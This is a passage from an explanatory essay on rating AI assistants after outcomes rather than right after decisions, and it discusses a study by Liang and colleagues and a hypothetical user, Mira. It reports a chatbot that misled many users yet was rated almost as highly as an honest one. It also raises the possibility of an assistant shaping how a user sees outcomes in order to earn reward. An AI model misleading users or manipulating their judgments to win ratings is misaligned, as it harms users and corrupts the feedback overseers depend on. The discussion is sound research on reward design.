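| Rating just after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
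| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost the same just after the decision, although one had misled many of its users. A company that collected ratings only then would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

#### Why hindsight is more than a delay

The second rating came in the same session as the first, so the experiment didn't test whether anything faded. People changed their minds because they learned a fact about the product. If Liang and colleagues had made them wait a month without telling them that fact, many would presumably have stayed satisfied.

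People may not make any such discovery when they rate their life satisfaction again. It is easy to check whether a television has 8K resolution, but no single fact would show Mira that her 8 should have been a 7. Someone who took bad advice about a job might find out within a month and then give a lower rating, but someone whose idea of an 8 had changed would have nothing to find out.

The method also depends on the chatbot not influencing the evidence. Liang and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that a chatbot can influence what people expect to happen, but has no incentive to distort an outcome that a separate simulation produces without seeing the conversation. An assistant that talks with Mira throughout the month can also influence how she sees the outcome.

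Simulating the outcome would avoid the wait, but predicting how a conversation will affect someone's life over several months is much harder than checking a product's features. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss consequences that unfold in many stages. A language model produced all the judgments they used for training, and in their study with real people, the chatbots gave prewritten replies.

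Asking later removes the reward for a cheerful talk just before the survey, but it also removes the reward for real gains that fade. If Mira had got used to being on good terms with her sister by the time of the survey, she would answer 7 as usual, and the assistant would get no credit for the reconciliation.
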